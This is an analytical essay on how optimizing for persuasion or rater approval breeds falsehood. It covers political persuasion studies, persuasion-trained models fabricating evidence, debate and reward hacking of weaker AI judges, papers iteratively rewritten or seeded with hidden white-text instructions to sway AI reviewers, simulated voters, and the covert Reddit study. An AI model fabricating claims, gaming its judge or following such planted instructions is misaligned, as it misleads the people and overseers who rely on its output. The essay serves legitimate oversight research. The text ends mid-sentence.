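Even a small difference in persuasiveness between true and false messages matters, because selection magnifies it. Suppose half of the candidate messages are true, and the true ones are on average half a standard deviation more persuasive. If a model predicts persuasiveness perfectly, the message it selects will be true about 71% of the time with 12 candidates and about 84% with 1,000. If false messages have that advantage instead, the selected message will be false at those same rates. If neither kind has an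 advantage, the selected message will be false half the time, however many candidates there are.

Writers have found support for both views in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, welcomes the finding that models persuade more when they supply more information, because it means they persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) stresses that the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate.

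### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100, and counted any claim rated above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. The table shows how some changes to the AI affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

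| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Telling a large Llama model to fabricate information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

Instructing the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence reduced its share of accurate claims to 62%, from 78% under the other instructions.

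The researchers also identified the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, instructions, training and personal data. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. The AI made more checkable claims in these conversations (22.1 per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6), and a larger share of those claims were inaccurate (29.7%, compared with an average of 16.0%).

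Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims. The figures work out to roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, and 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. At about 0.3 points of persuasion per claim, the 16.5 additional claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points, even if false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. David Rand, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws and making up claims".

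Two results support this explanation. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, and telling the model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. But the second result is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.51 percentage points. Even with ten claims per conversation, that is about one more false claim in every four conversations, which is too few to show much about how well false claims persuade.

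False claims mislead voters whether they cause the persuasion or only accompany it. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, a campaign with plenty of true evidence could drop them and lose little persuasive power, while a campaign with a weak case would lose more.

### When the position itself is false

Most political positions have no agreed truth value, so Hackenburg and colleagues could check the claims made in an argument but not its conclusion. Costello and colleagues used conspiracy theories, 91% of which their fact-checking system rated false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could easily be chance. The ordinary version gave similar results. Arguing against a theory, which was usually the true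 side, produced large changes more often. It moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favour.

In a comparison of leading models that were asked to promote theories and allowed to invent evidence, the models that lied more were not more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points with 41% of its claims false, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points with 89% false. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points.

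GPT-4o was clearly more persuasive against conspiracy theories than for them when the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. Its effect in favour of the theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect against them hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the unrestricted version's.

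Accurate facts can therefore still mislead. In each of the first three studies, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 5 to 12 points. The AI picked suggestive facts and left out the context, like the adviser in Rushing's story.

People were more careful about what they would pass on than about what they believed. The share of participants willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 24 points after arguments against it, but rose by at most 9 points with any model after arguments for it. A search for messages people will pass on might therefore favour truth more than a search for messages they will believe, although these participants only wrote mock posts.

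Raters face questions more like those in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. On the last question, the AI always argued against the student's answer. In the first experiment, it persuaded 82% of students when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, which is not a significant difference. The students had initially got only 49% of the questions right, no better than guessing, so they had little knowledge to help them recognize a true answer. Across four experiments, true answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people were very confident beforehand.

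Feedback helped people more than their own judgment of the arguments did. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted advice from a consistently right AI 67% of the time and from a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they accepted advice from the consistently right AI 38% of the time and from the consistently wrong one 48% of the time. A rater who never learns the right answers is in the same position as the people without feedback.

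### Training to win over an audience

Selecting among 12 or 20 replies is a mild search. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences when selling electronics, campaigning for office and posting about the news. For each product, candidate or news article, a model wrote competing messages, and an audience of 20 chose between them. GPT-4o mini simulated all 20 people, using a short biography for each.

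El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the messages that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to them. Text feedback also trains it to predict what each audience member thought of the messages, so the model that writes the messages becomes a judgment model too. They then used GPT-4o to check new messages for deception by comparing them with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles.

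El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the engagement figures come from a single trained model. The sales figures combine two training methods, and the election figures combine the vote gain from Llama with the increase in disinformation from Qwen. The next table gives matching results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

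| Setting and model | Win rate against the untrained version | Deceptive messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In sales, the increases amounted to only three or four more misleading pitches out of 1,024. The increase was larger for Qwen's social media posts, where about 32 more contained disinformation. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so gaining popularity didn't require deception.

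The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't tell an invented detail from an informative one. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and might punish such inventions. They compared trained models with untrained ones, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the audience's preferences.

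Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect, again with a simulated audience. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in Old Bailey cases, rewarding them for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so any evidence not on the list was fabricated. When the juror started with a 10% chance of convicting, 100 training steps increased the smaller model's average shift in belief from 49 to 86 points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

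Rand's explanation fits these results too. After training with a juror who started at 50%, the model fabricated evidence in 73% of trials. With the sceptical juror, it did so in nearly all of them, presumably because the real evidence ran out sooner. Misrepresentation, fabrication and logical argument were all among the strategies most strongly associated with large shifts in belief. The reward didn't distinguish between them, so training could reinforce whichever strategy the model found first.

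The fabrication wasn't always deliberate. Wei and colleagues showed the models claims that they or earlier versions had fabricated and asked whether the claims were true. Later versions accepted more of these claims than earlier versions did, so training had weakened their ability to tell real evidence from fabricated evidence. An overseer looking for signs of intentional lying would miss some fabrications.

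### Giving the persuader an opponent

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the proposal's premise as the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

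Suppose an AI presents a proof of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. If an opponent points to the faulty step, the judge needs to check only that step. Irving and colleagues expressed this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who hears one argument and can make only quick checks can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is far larger.

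The result assumes that the judge gets the final small question right and that the honest debater can find the flaw, but finding it might take far more computation than creating it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes later theoretical work on debates designed so that an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more.

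In principle, searching for persuasive arguments in a debate helps the judge, because each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Some experiments support this. Carro and colleagues report that when Khan and colleagues optimized AI debaters for persuasiveness, judges became more accurate. But those debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the benefit shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so part of it came from having someone find the relevant passage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found another possible advantage for honest debaters, but it favours true claims only to the extent that the models' beliefs are correct.

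Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, without giving either side a hidden text. Each human judge read one debate. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so the final 9-point difference between them could be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is stronger evidence, although that group had more room to improve.

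AI judges gained less from debate. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When seven copies of the same model discussed a debate, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, judges in the minority abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones.

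Debaters can still exploit human error. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, fallacies or early framing, and kept only rewrites that won over at least one of six language models and put off none. The rewrites selected by this small search against simulated respondents also swayed people. Among 369 human judges, verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, with a plausible range of 3 to 14. The analysis pooled rewrites for the right and wrong sides, so it does not show whether rhetoric favours true or false claims.

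Training puts more pressure on the judge than a single debate does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When they also trained the model to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers.

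This depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both experiments used AI judges, so they don't show how well human raters would resist being misled under the same training.

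### Penalizing persuasive falsehoods

Another proposal is to train AI to be bad at persuading people of falsehoods. Experts would judge its arguments on questions with provable answers, and it would lose reward whenever it convinced them of something false. This inability is meant to carry over to subjects such as moral philosophy, where nobody can check the answer, much as models trained to misbehave in one narrow way often start misbehaving in others.

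A penalty for winning approval of wrong arguments can be too small to discourage rhetorical tricks. Suppose a trick raises experts' approval rate by 10 percentage points whether an argument is right or wrong, and 80% of the AI's arguments are right. If approval of a right argument earns one point and approval of a wrong one loses one point, the trick still gains an average of 0.06 points per argument. The penalty would have to be four times the reward to cancel that gain.

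Even then, the AI might learn to avoid the trick only on questions that look checkable. This is the same gap that separates the human simulator from the direct translator. The training data would also be dangerous, because anyone who had it could reverse the penalty and train an AI that specializes in fooling experts.

Wei and colleagues also tested penalizing methods instead of results. Their prosecutor models lost reward for each manipulative strategy an AI judge detected, from a list of 11 that included fabrication and threats. After 200 training steps, the models used these strategies about 55% less than before training. But the shift in belief grew by only about 27%, compared with 75% or more in the runs without a penalty. Distortion was harder to reduce than coercion. In a separate test, models trained to recognize their own fabrications became almost perfect at it, but they used about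 as many manipulative strategies as models without that training.

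## Use on peer reviewers and voters

A message may work on the judgment model but not on the overseer, though this is less likely when the overseer is a language model that anyone can pay to use. An author whose paper will go to an AI reviewer can have the same model, or a closely related one, review successive drafts before the deadline. Political campaigns have no copy of the electorate to test messages on, so they have to rely on simulated voters and experiments with real ones.

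### Papers rewritten for AI reviewers

Conferences are turning to AI because submissions have outgrown the supply of reviewers. Submissions to ICML, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, 2026) describes a trial at another conference, AAAI-26, where all 22,977 papers that reached full review received an AI-written review. Some reviewers also have a chatbot write their reviews without disclosing it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examines 75,800 reviews from the 2026 round of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and detection software had labelled 21% of them as entirely AI-written.

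Baumann and colleagues then tried the simplest way of getting a higher score from an AI reviewer. They gave a language model a paper and an AI review of it and asked for a rewrite, which cost about 25 cents and involved no new experiments. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

Searching through successive rewrites of a paper improves its AI reviews more than a single rewrite does. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, revised papers for up to eight rounds and kept a new version only if AI reviews of it were more favourable. They allowed changes to the presentation, such as the abstract and the discussion, but not to the experiments, figures, proofs or numerical results.

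| AI reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Papers that gained at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

Revision without an adversarial aim could achieve much of this gain. On a subset of the papers, an AI agent that kept revising the whole text in this way gained 0.90 points with Sonnet 4 and 0.55 with Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1.53 and 1.02 for the full method. Some of those revisions may have made the papers clearer, which a reviewer ought to reward.

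The revision of one paper, which tested its method on only two datasets, is harder to defend. The AI reviewer first criticized two datasets as too few for a leading conference. The revised version described the same two datasets as complementary, and the reviewer then counted them as a strength. The paper's score rose from 3, a clear rejection, to 6, a borderline acceptance. When a paper's weaknesses came from real gaps in its experiments, however, scores levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5.

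Keeping only the higher-scoring versions seems to matter a great deal. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) put 984 papers through ten rounds of AI review and cosmetic editing, but kept every edit whether or not it raised the score. At the end, 36% of papers scored higher than at the start and 22% scored lower. When the same model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% scored higher and 28% lower, so editing helped, but a good part of the 36% was noise. Allowing the model to fabricate results didn't make the editing more effective, perhaps because it seldom did so or because the invented material contradicted the rest of the paper.

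#### When the author has the wrong copy

An author often doesn't know which model or prompt a conference will use to review papers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*. They changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of a typical conference paper, and in most runs tried 20 candidate versions, for about $1. With the best of three kinds of rewriting for each paper, scores rose significantly for about 38% of 80 rejected conference papers. Using three kinds gives each paper three chances to score higher by luck, but at the significance level they used, luck alone would produce a significant rise for at most 14% of papers.

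With a different reviewing model or prompt, the rewritten abstracts succeeded less often, but when they did, the gains were about as large. Journal papers were harder to inflate. Among 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, the method worked on 20% with one reviewing model. With the other it worked on 5%, or one paper, which is what chance would produce.

AI reviewers also differ enough that a copy of one may not predict another's ratings. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 ICLR submissions. The average rating ranged from 3.95 out of 10 with Claude Haiku 5.5 to 8.43 with Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text. The correlation between two reviewers' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, depending on the pair. An author who tunes a paper to the wrong reviewer could lose much of the benefit, as Dezfouli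 and colleagues' adversaries did when they faced an opponent they hadn't trained against. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their reviewing models and prompts so that outsiders can check them, but this would also let authors know which model to target.

#### Papers with no research behind them

The studies so far left the papers' scientific content unchanged. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 instead wrote papers around invented results, and three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. The researchers first ran the reviewers on 200 real ICLR submissions and set the acceptance threshold to match the conference's own acceptance rate of 32% as closely as possible.

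Fabricated papers that reported extraordinary improvements passed this threshold 67% of the time, and 82% of the time when the researchers lowered it slightly. Papers that used other kinds of misrepresentation passed the stricter threshold 32% to 54% of the time, so even the least successful kind passed about as often as real research. The generator had no access to the reviewers and received no feedback from them, so fluent writing and impressive numbers were enough to persuade them without any search.

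The reviewers sometimes noticed that something was wrong and recommended acceptance anyway. The reviewer that raised integrity concerns most often, o3, did so for 38% of the boastful papers and still gave a third of those a passing score. Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication didn't solve this. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that drew at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. The warnings were also unreliable, since o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones. Newer models may well give more reliable warnings, but the more lasting problem is that a reviewer's warnings had so little effect on its score. A conference could fix that by sending every flagged paper to a person.

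### Whether human reviewers follow

None of these experiments appears to have shown human reviewers both the original and the revised version of a paper, so they leave unmeasured whether edits that sway a judgment model also sway human reviewers. Li and colleagues assume that experts would judge the two versions about equally good. Hatzel and colleagues say they can't tell whether the edits would sway people, and call for a study to find out.

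The indirect evidence is mixed. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific text that a language model had improved, mostly because they found it clearer and more exciting. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that 45% of participants liked an AI-edited abstract best, many more than chose a fully human or fully AI-written one. But this preference came from participants who knew how each abstract had been produced, and those who had to guess showed no significant preference.

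Other results suggest that people can dislike what AI reviewers prefer. *LLM-REVal* (2025) examined the 15 pairs of papers in which AI reviewers most strongly preferred an AI-written paper to a human-written one on the same subject. People judged the human-written paper better in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one better in 33.3%. The sample is small, and choosing the pairs with the strongest AI preferences makes it likely that the AI reviewers had overrated the AI-written papers. Leysen and colleagues also cite an analysis of real reviews in which human reviewers gave lower scores to weak papers that contained detectable AI text, but not to strong papers that did.

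Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Human reviewers also hardly agree with each other, which weakens this as evidence that a search against an AI reviewer would transfer badly. Hatzel and colleagues quote a correlation of 0.18 between human reviews of the same paper at ICLR and found 0.26 in their own data. Nobody can predict a single human reviewer well, and an AI reviewer may do so nearly as well as another human. These correlations don't show whether AI and human reviewers would prefer the same version of one paper, which is what an author would need to know.

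An AI reviewer can also affect whether a paper is accepted without changing what humans think of the paper itself, because people read its review. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews in which AI-assisted reviewers gave scores about 0.14 points higher than other reviewers of the same paper and raised its chance of acceptance by 3.1%. But *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews matched the final decision somewhat less often than human reviews did, so the people who decide may give them less weight.

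The best evidence on AI assistance comes from a randomized experiment at ICML 2026. Kim and colleagues compared reviewers who had to work without language models with reviewers who could use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to evaluate anything. The acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were nearly identical. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the first group and 91.5% of the second said they had used a language model, so the groups still differed a good deal in practice. This kind of help doesn't seem to inflate scores in general, although 36.5% of the second group said they had used AI in ways the rules forbade. The experiment wasn't designed to show what happens when an author has written the paper to impress the reviewer's assistant.

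### What conferences require

Conferences regulate reviewers more closely than they regulate authors. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, authors could insist on reviewers who used no language models, and even the permissive version of the rules barred reviewers from asking AI about a paper's strengths and weaknesses. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited assistance, but reviewers must disclose it and submit the assessment they first wrote themselves, which at least preserves a human judgment formed before they used AI on the text. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submissions with language models it hasn't approved, and is running an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, with open-ended AI help, or with more structured help.

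Enforcement catches only careless reviewers. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organizers detected AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by reviewers who had agreed not to use it. ICML found them by hiding instructions to language models in the papers under review, according to Kim and colleagues. The organizers rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted. The survey suggests that many more reviewers broke the rule without being caught.

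Some authors have hidden text in their papers, in white letters on a white background, that tells an AI reviewer to be positive. They face severe penalties for this, and ICLR treats it as collusion if it produces a favourable AI review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a detection prompt that identifies many hidden instructions but works less well once attackers adapt to it.

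No such rule stops an author from rewording an abstract 20 times and submitting the version that an AI reviewer likes best. Yang and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues both point out that these revisions break no current conference policy. A rule against them would be difficult to write without also forbidding ordinary editing. Conferences have even encouraged authors to consult AI first. Before the 2026 deadline, ICML and Google used an AI tool to give authors feedback on about 4,500 papers, and kept this entirely separate from the review process. If a conference ever used the same tool to judge papers, it would have given authors access to the model that judges their work.

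Disclosure is the other main requirement. From 2027, every ICLR submission must include a section on how the authors used AI. Leysen and colleagues changed only this section and found that disclosing ordinary uses, such as help with writing or code, had no significant effect on AI reviewers' ratings. Three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the section said an AI agent had run the experiments and drafted the paper. In a simulation where one of these three made all the decisions, a single author who admitted this would have been 8 to 18 percentage points more likely to have an otherwise accepted paper rejected. An author who can test different statements on the reviewer in advance would notice the penalty and might choose a vaguer statement.

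### Simulated voters and tested advertisements

Campaigns can try a draft advertisement on thousands of simulated voters within minutes. Startups such as Aaru sell simulations of whole populations, while older firms test messages on real people.

Evidence on the accuracy of simulated voters is patchy. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, describes a comparison of simulated answers with the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Of the relationships estimated from the simulated answers, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and nearly a third of these (about 15% of the total) pointed in the opposite direction. The answers also changed when the researchers adjusted the prompt or repeated the test after a model update. In a study of Chilean opinion, simulated answers were much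 more accurate on some questions about trust, but accuracy varied widely among questions and groups. The article also cites the Pew Research Center's concerns that AI-generated estimates stereotype demographic groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate disagreement.

These comparisons concern what voters think rather than what would change their minds. None tested whether the advertisement that simulated voters liked best also did best with real voters.

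*Fake Plastic Voters* (2026), by Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab and colleagues, examines when a party is justified in using simulated focus groups. In an interview with Karpas (*Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, 2026), Novelli said this depends first on what the focus group is for. A party that wants to understand how people make sense of politics shouldn't use a simulation, because it misses the silences and embarrassment that a human group reveals. A party that wants help with a decision, such as which message to use, may use one, depending on how risky the decision is and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. Internal brainstorming carries almost no risk, but Novelli would rule out simulation for deciding whether to enter an alliance, because the risk is high.

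Models of people range in fidelity from personas invented by a chatbot to digital twins of named individuals. Invented personas tend towards average opinions and miss outliers, who can have a disproportionate influence on others. Digital twins may be more accurate, but they raise legal problems and take more computing. Novelli therefore favours an intermediate option, a synthetic population that statistically matches the real one without copying any individual.

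This advice does more to keep a party from fooling itself than to protect voters. It allows a party to test messages, and testing many messages and sending the most persuasive is a form of search, even if the stakes of each choice are modest. In the same interview, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, also worried that if politicians learn what the public thinks from AI and then repeat it to the public, the artificial opinion could help shape real public opinion.

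Campaigns already have a good alternative to these models, which is to run experiments on people. Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests messages on survey respondents. The experiments were the company's complete archive, so the results aren't skewed by campaigns publishing only their successes. Common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive poorly predicted the modest differences between advertisements. A theory that worked in one context often failed in another, so campaigns have to test their advertisements, which favours the well funded.

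Replacing these respondents with simulated ones would save a Senate campaign little money. The archive averages roughly 800 respondents per advertisement, which at $2.50 each comes to about $2,000, a trivial amount compared with the cost of airtime. Simulated voters would be more useful to a small campaign, or to anyone who wanted to screen thousands of drafts before paying to test the best few on people.

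As of early December 2026, a month after the American midterms, no one appears to have published a measurement of how many votes simulated testing or AI persuasion moved in any of the year's elections. Measuring this would be hard. A researcher could show one random group of voters the advertisement a model had picked and another group an average one, but a simple comparison would need about 39,000 voters in each group to reliably detect a difference of 1 percentage point in their votes. The gains consistent with Hewitt and colleagues' figures for a presidential race are mostly smaller than that, so the lack of a measured effect is weak evidence that there was none.

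### The Reddit experiment

The University of Zurich's covert study on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView is the closest thing to a field test of AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted well over a thousand AI-written comments. Users of the forum award "deltas" to persuasive replies, so the researchers had a public record of which comments succeeded and a large archive of past arguments that had or hadn't earned a delta.

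For each post, the researchers had language models write several candidate replies, and a language model acting as judge picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This is best-of-n selection with a simulated judge. A person briefly checked the chosen reply before it was posted. One version of the system also received another model's guesses about the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the user's earlier posts. A second version worked from the post alone, and a third had been trained on comments that had won deltas.

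According to the draft paper the researchers circulated, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Personal information made hardly any difference, and the version trained to imitate successful comments did worst. Both findings resemble later results from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with paid volunteers. The draft compared the three versions with each other and with ordinary users, so it doesn't show how much the selection of replies contributed. Some of the advantage may also have come from the invented identities and from the care the researchers took over every comment, since most users of the forum write theirs quickly.

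The study caused widespread anger when the forum's moderators made it public in April 2025. Users had not consented, the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the system had inferred people's private characteristics from their posts. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish. Nobody on the forum seems to have exposed the accounts while the experiment was running, even though its users regularly argue with strangers.

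### Laws and developers' policies

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

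The ban probably wouldn't cover an honest advertisement that a campaign picked with the help of simulated voters, because it deceives no one. The invented trauma counsellor on Reddit is closer to what the ban covers, but a prosecutor would still have to show that changing someone's mind in an online debate did significant harm. The ban is better suited to deceptive messages than to messages selected by a search, because each message in the search may be unobjectionable and only the selection process may target people's weaknesses.

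The Act separately classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which will bring duties such as risk management and human oversight when that part of the law takes effect. It exempts tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software for organizing a campaign. Whether a simulated focus group qualifies for the exemption is debatable, because voters never see the simulation but do see the advertisement it is used to make more effective.

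EU rules on political advertising, in full force since October 2025, require each political advertisement to carry a label that identifies its sponsor. Online, advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people supplied the data and explicitly consented to this use, and may not profile them by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or political opinion. Advertisers must also disclose whether AI helped to target or deliver an advertisement. These rules would hinder a campaign that built a digital twin of each voter, but would hardly restrict one that tested messages on simulated voters and showed everyone the one that did best. Google and Meta responded by stopping the sale of political advertising in the EU, which probably limits campaigns' reach more than any provision about AI does.

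AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the dangers they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company removed it in April 2025 and said it would address the problem in other ways, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its 2024 policy but thought the capability was too poorly understood to include in its commitments.

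The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, narrows these differences. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, and mentions both high-stakes decision-makers and large populations as possible targets. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, and Meta declined. The code is voluntary and applies to the companies that develop models rather than to the campaigns and authors who use them. A usage ban is also limited, because it can stop a campaign from using a company's service but not from downloading an open model and adding a reward model.

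## Making raters and reward models harder to exploit

Laws and company policies restrict who may use persuasive AI. Developers can also make ratings harder to exploit by improving the reward models that predict them or helping the people who give them. A better reward model reduces the model's errors in predicting ratings, but reducing raters' own mistakes takes better judgments or evidence that doesn't come from raters.

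### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same ratings, for example from different random starts. Their scores are usually close on ordinary answers and further apart on unusual ones, so developers can treat a wide spread as a warning. Suppose three models score one answer at 2, 2 and −1, and all three score another at 0.8. The first answer has the higher average, 1 against 0.8, but the second wins if developers use each answer's lowest score. A compromise is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average.

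Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

combined score = −β ln(average of exp(−r/β)).

Here r is each model's score, and a larger β makes disagreement among the models matter less. A very large β gives the plain average, and a β near zero gives the lowest score. With β at 1, the first answer in the example gets almost exactly zero.

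*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested pessimistic scoring, using a large reward model in place of human raters. Pessimistic scoring improved the results of best-of-n selection by up to 70% and practically eliminated the decline that comes from selecting among too many responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it, because all the models can make similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the earliest stage of training than when they differed only in the final stage, training on ratings.

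Disagreement is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found a correlation of −0.05 between disagreement and quality in a chatbot's normal output, compared with −0.70 among answers designed to exploit a reward model. A penalty for disagreement therefore adds mostly noise until the search reaches strange answers.

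### Limits on drift

A drift limit penalizes the generator for moving away from its starting point. Training maximizes the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the standard solution to this problem to compare any two outputs A and B:

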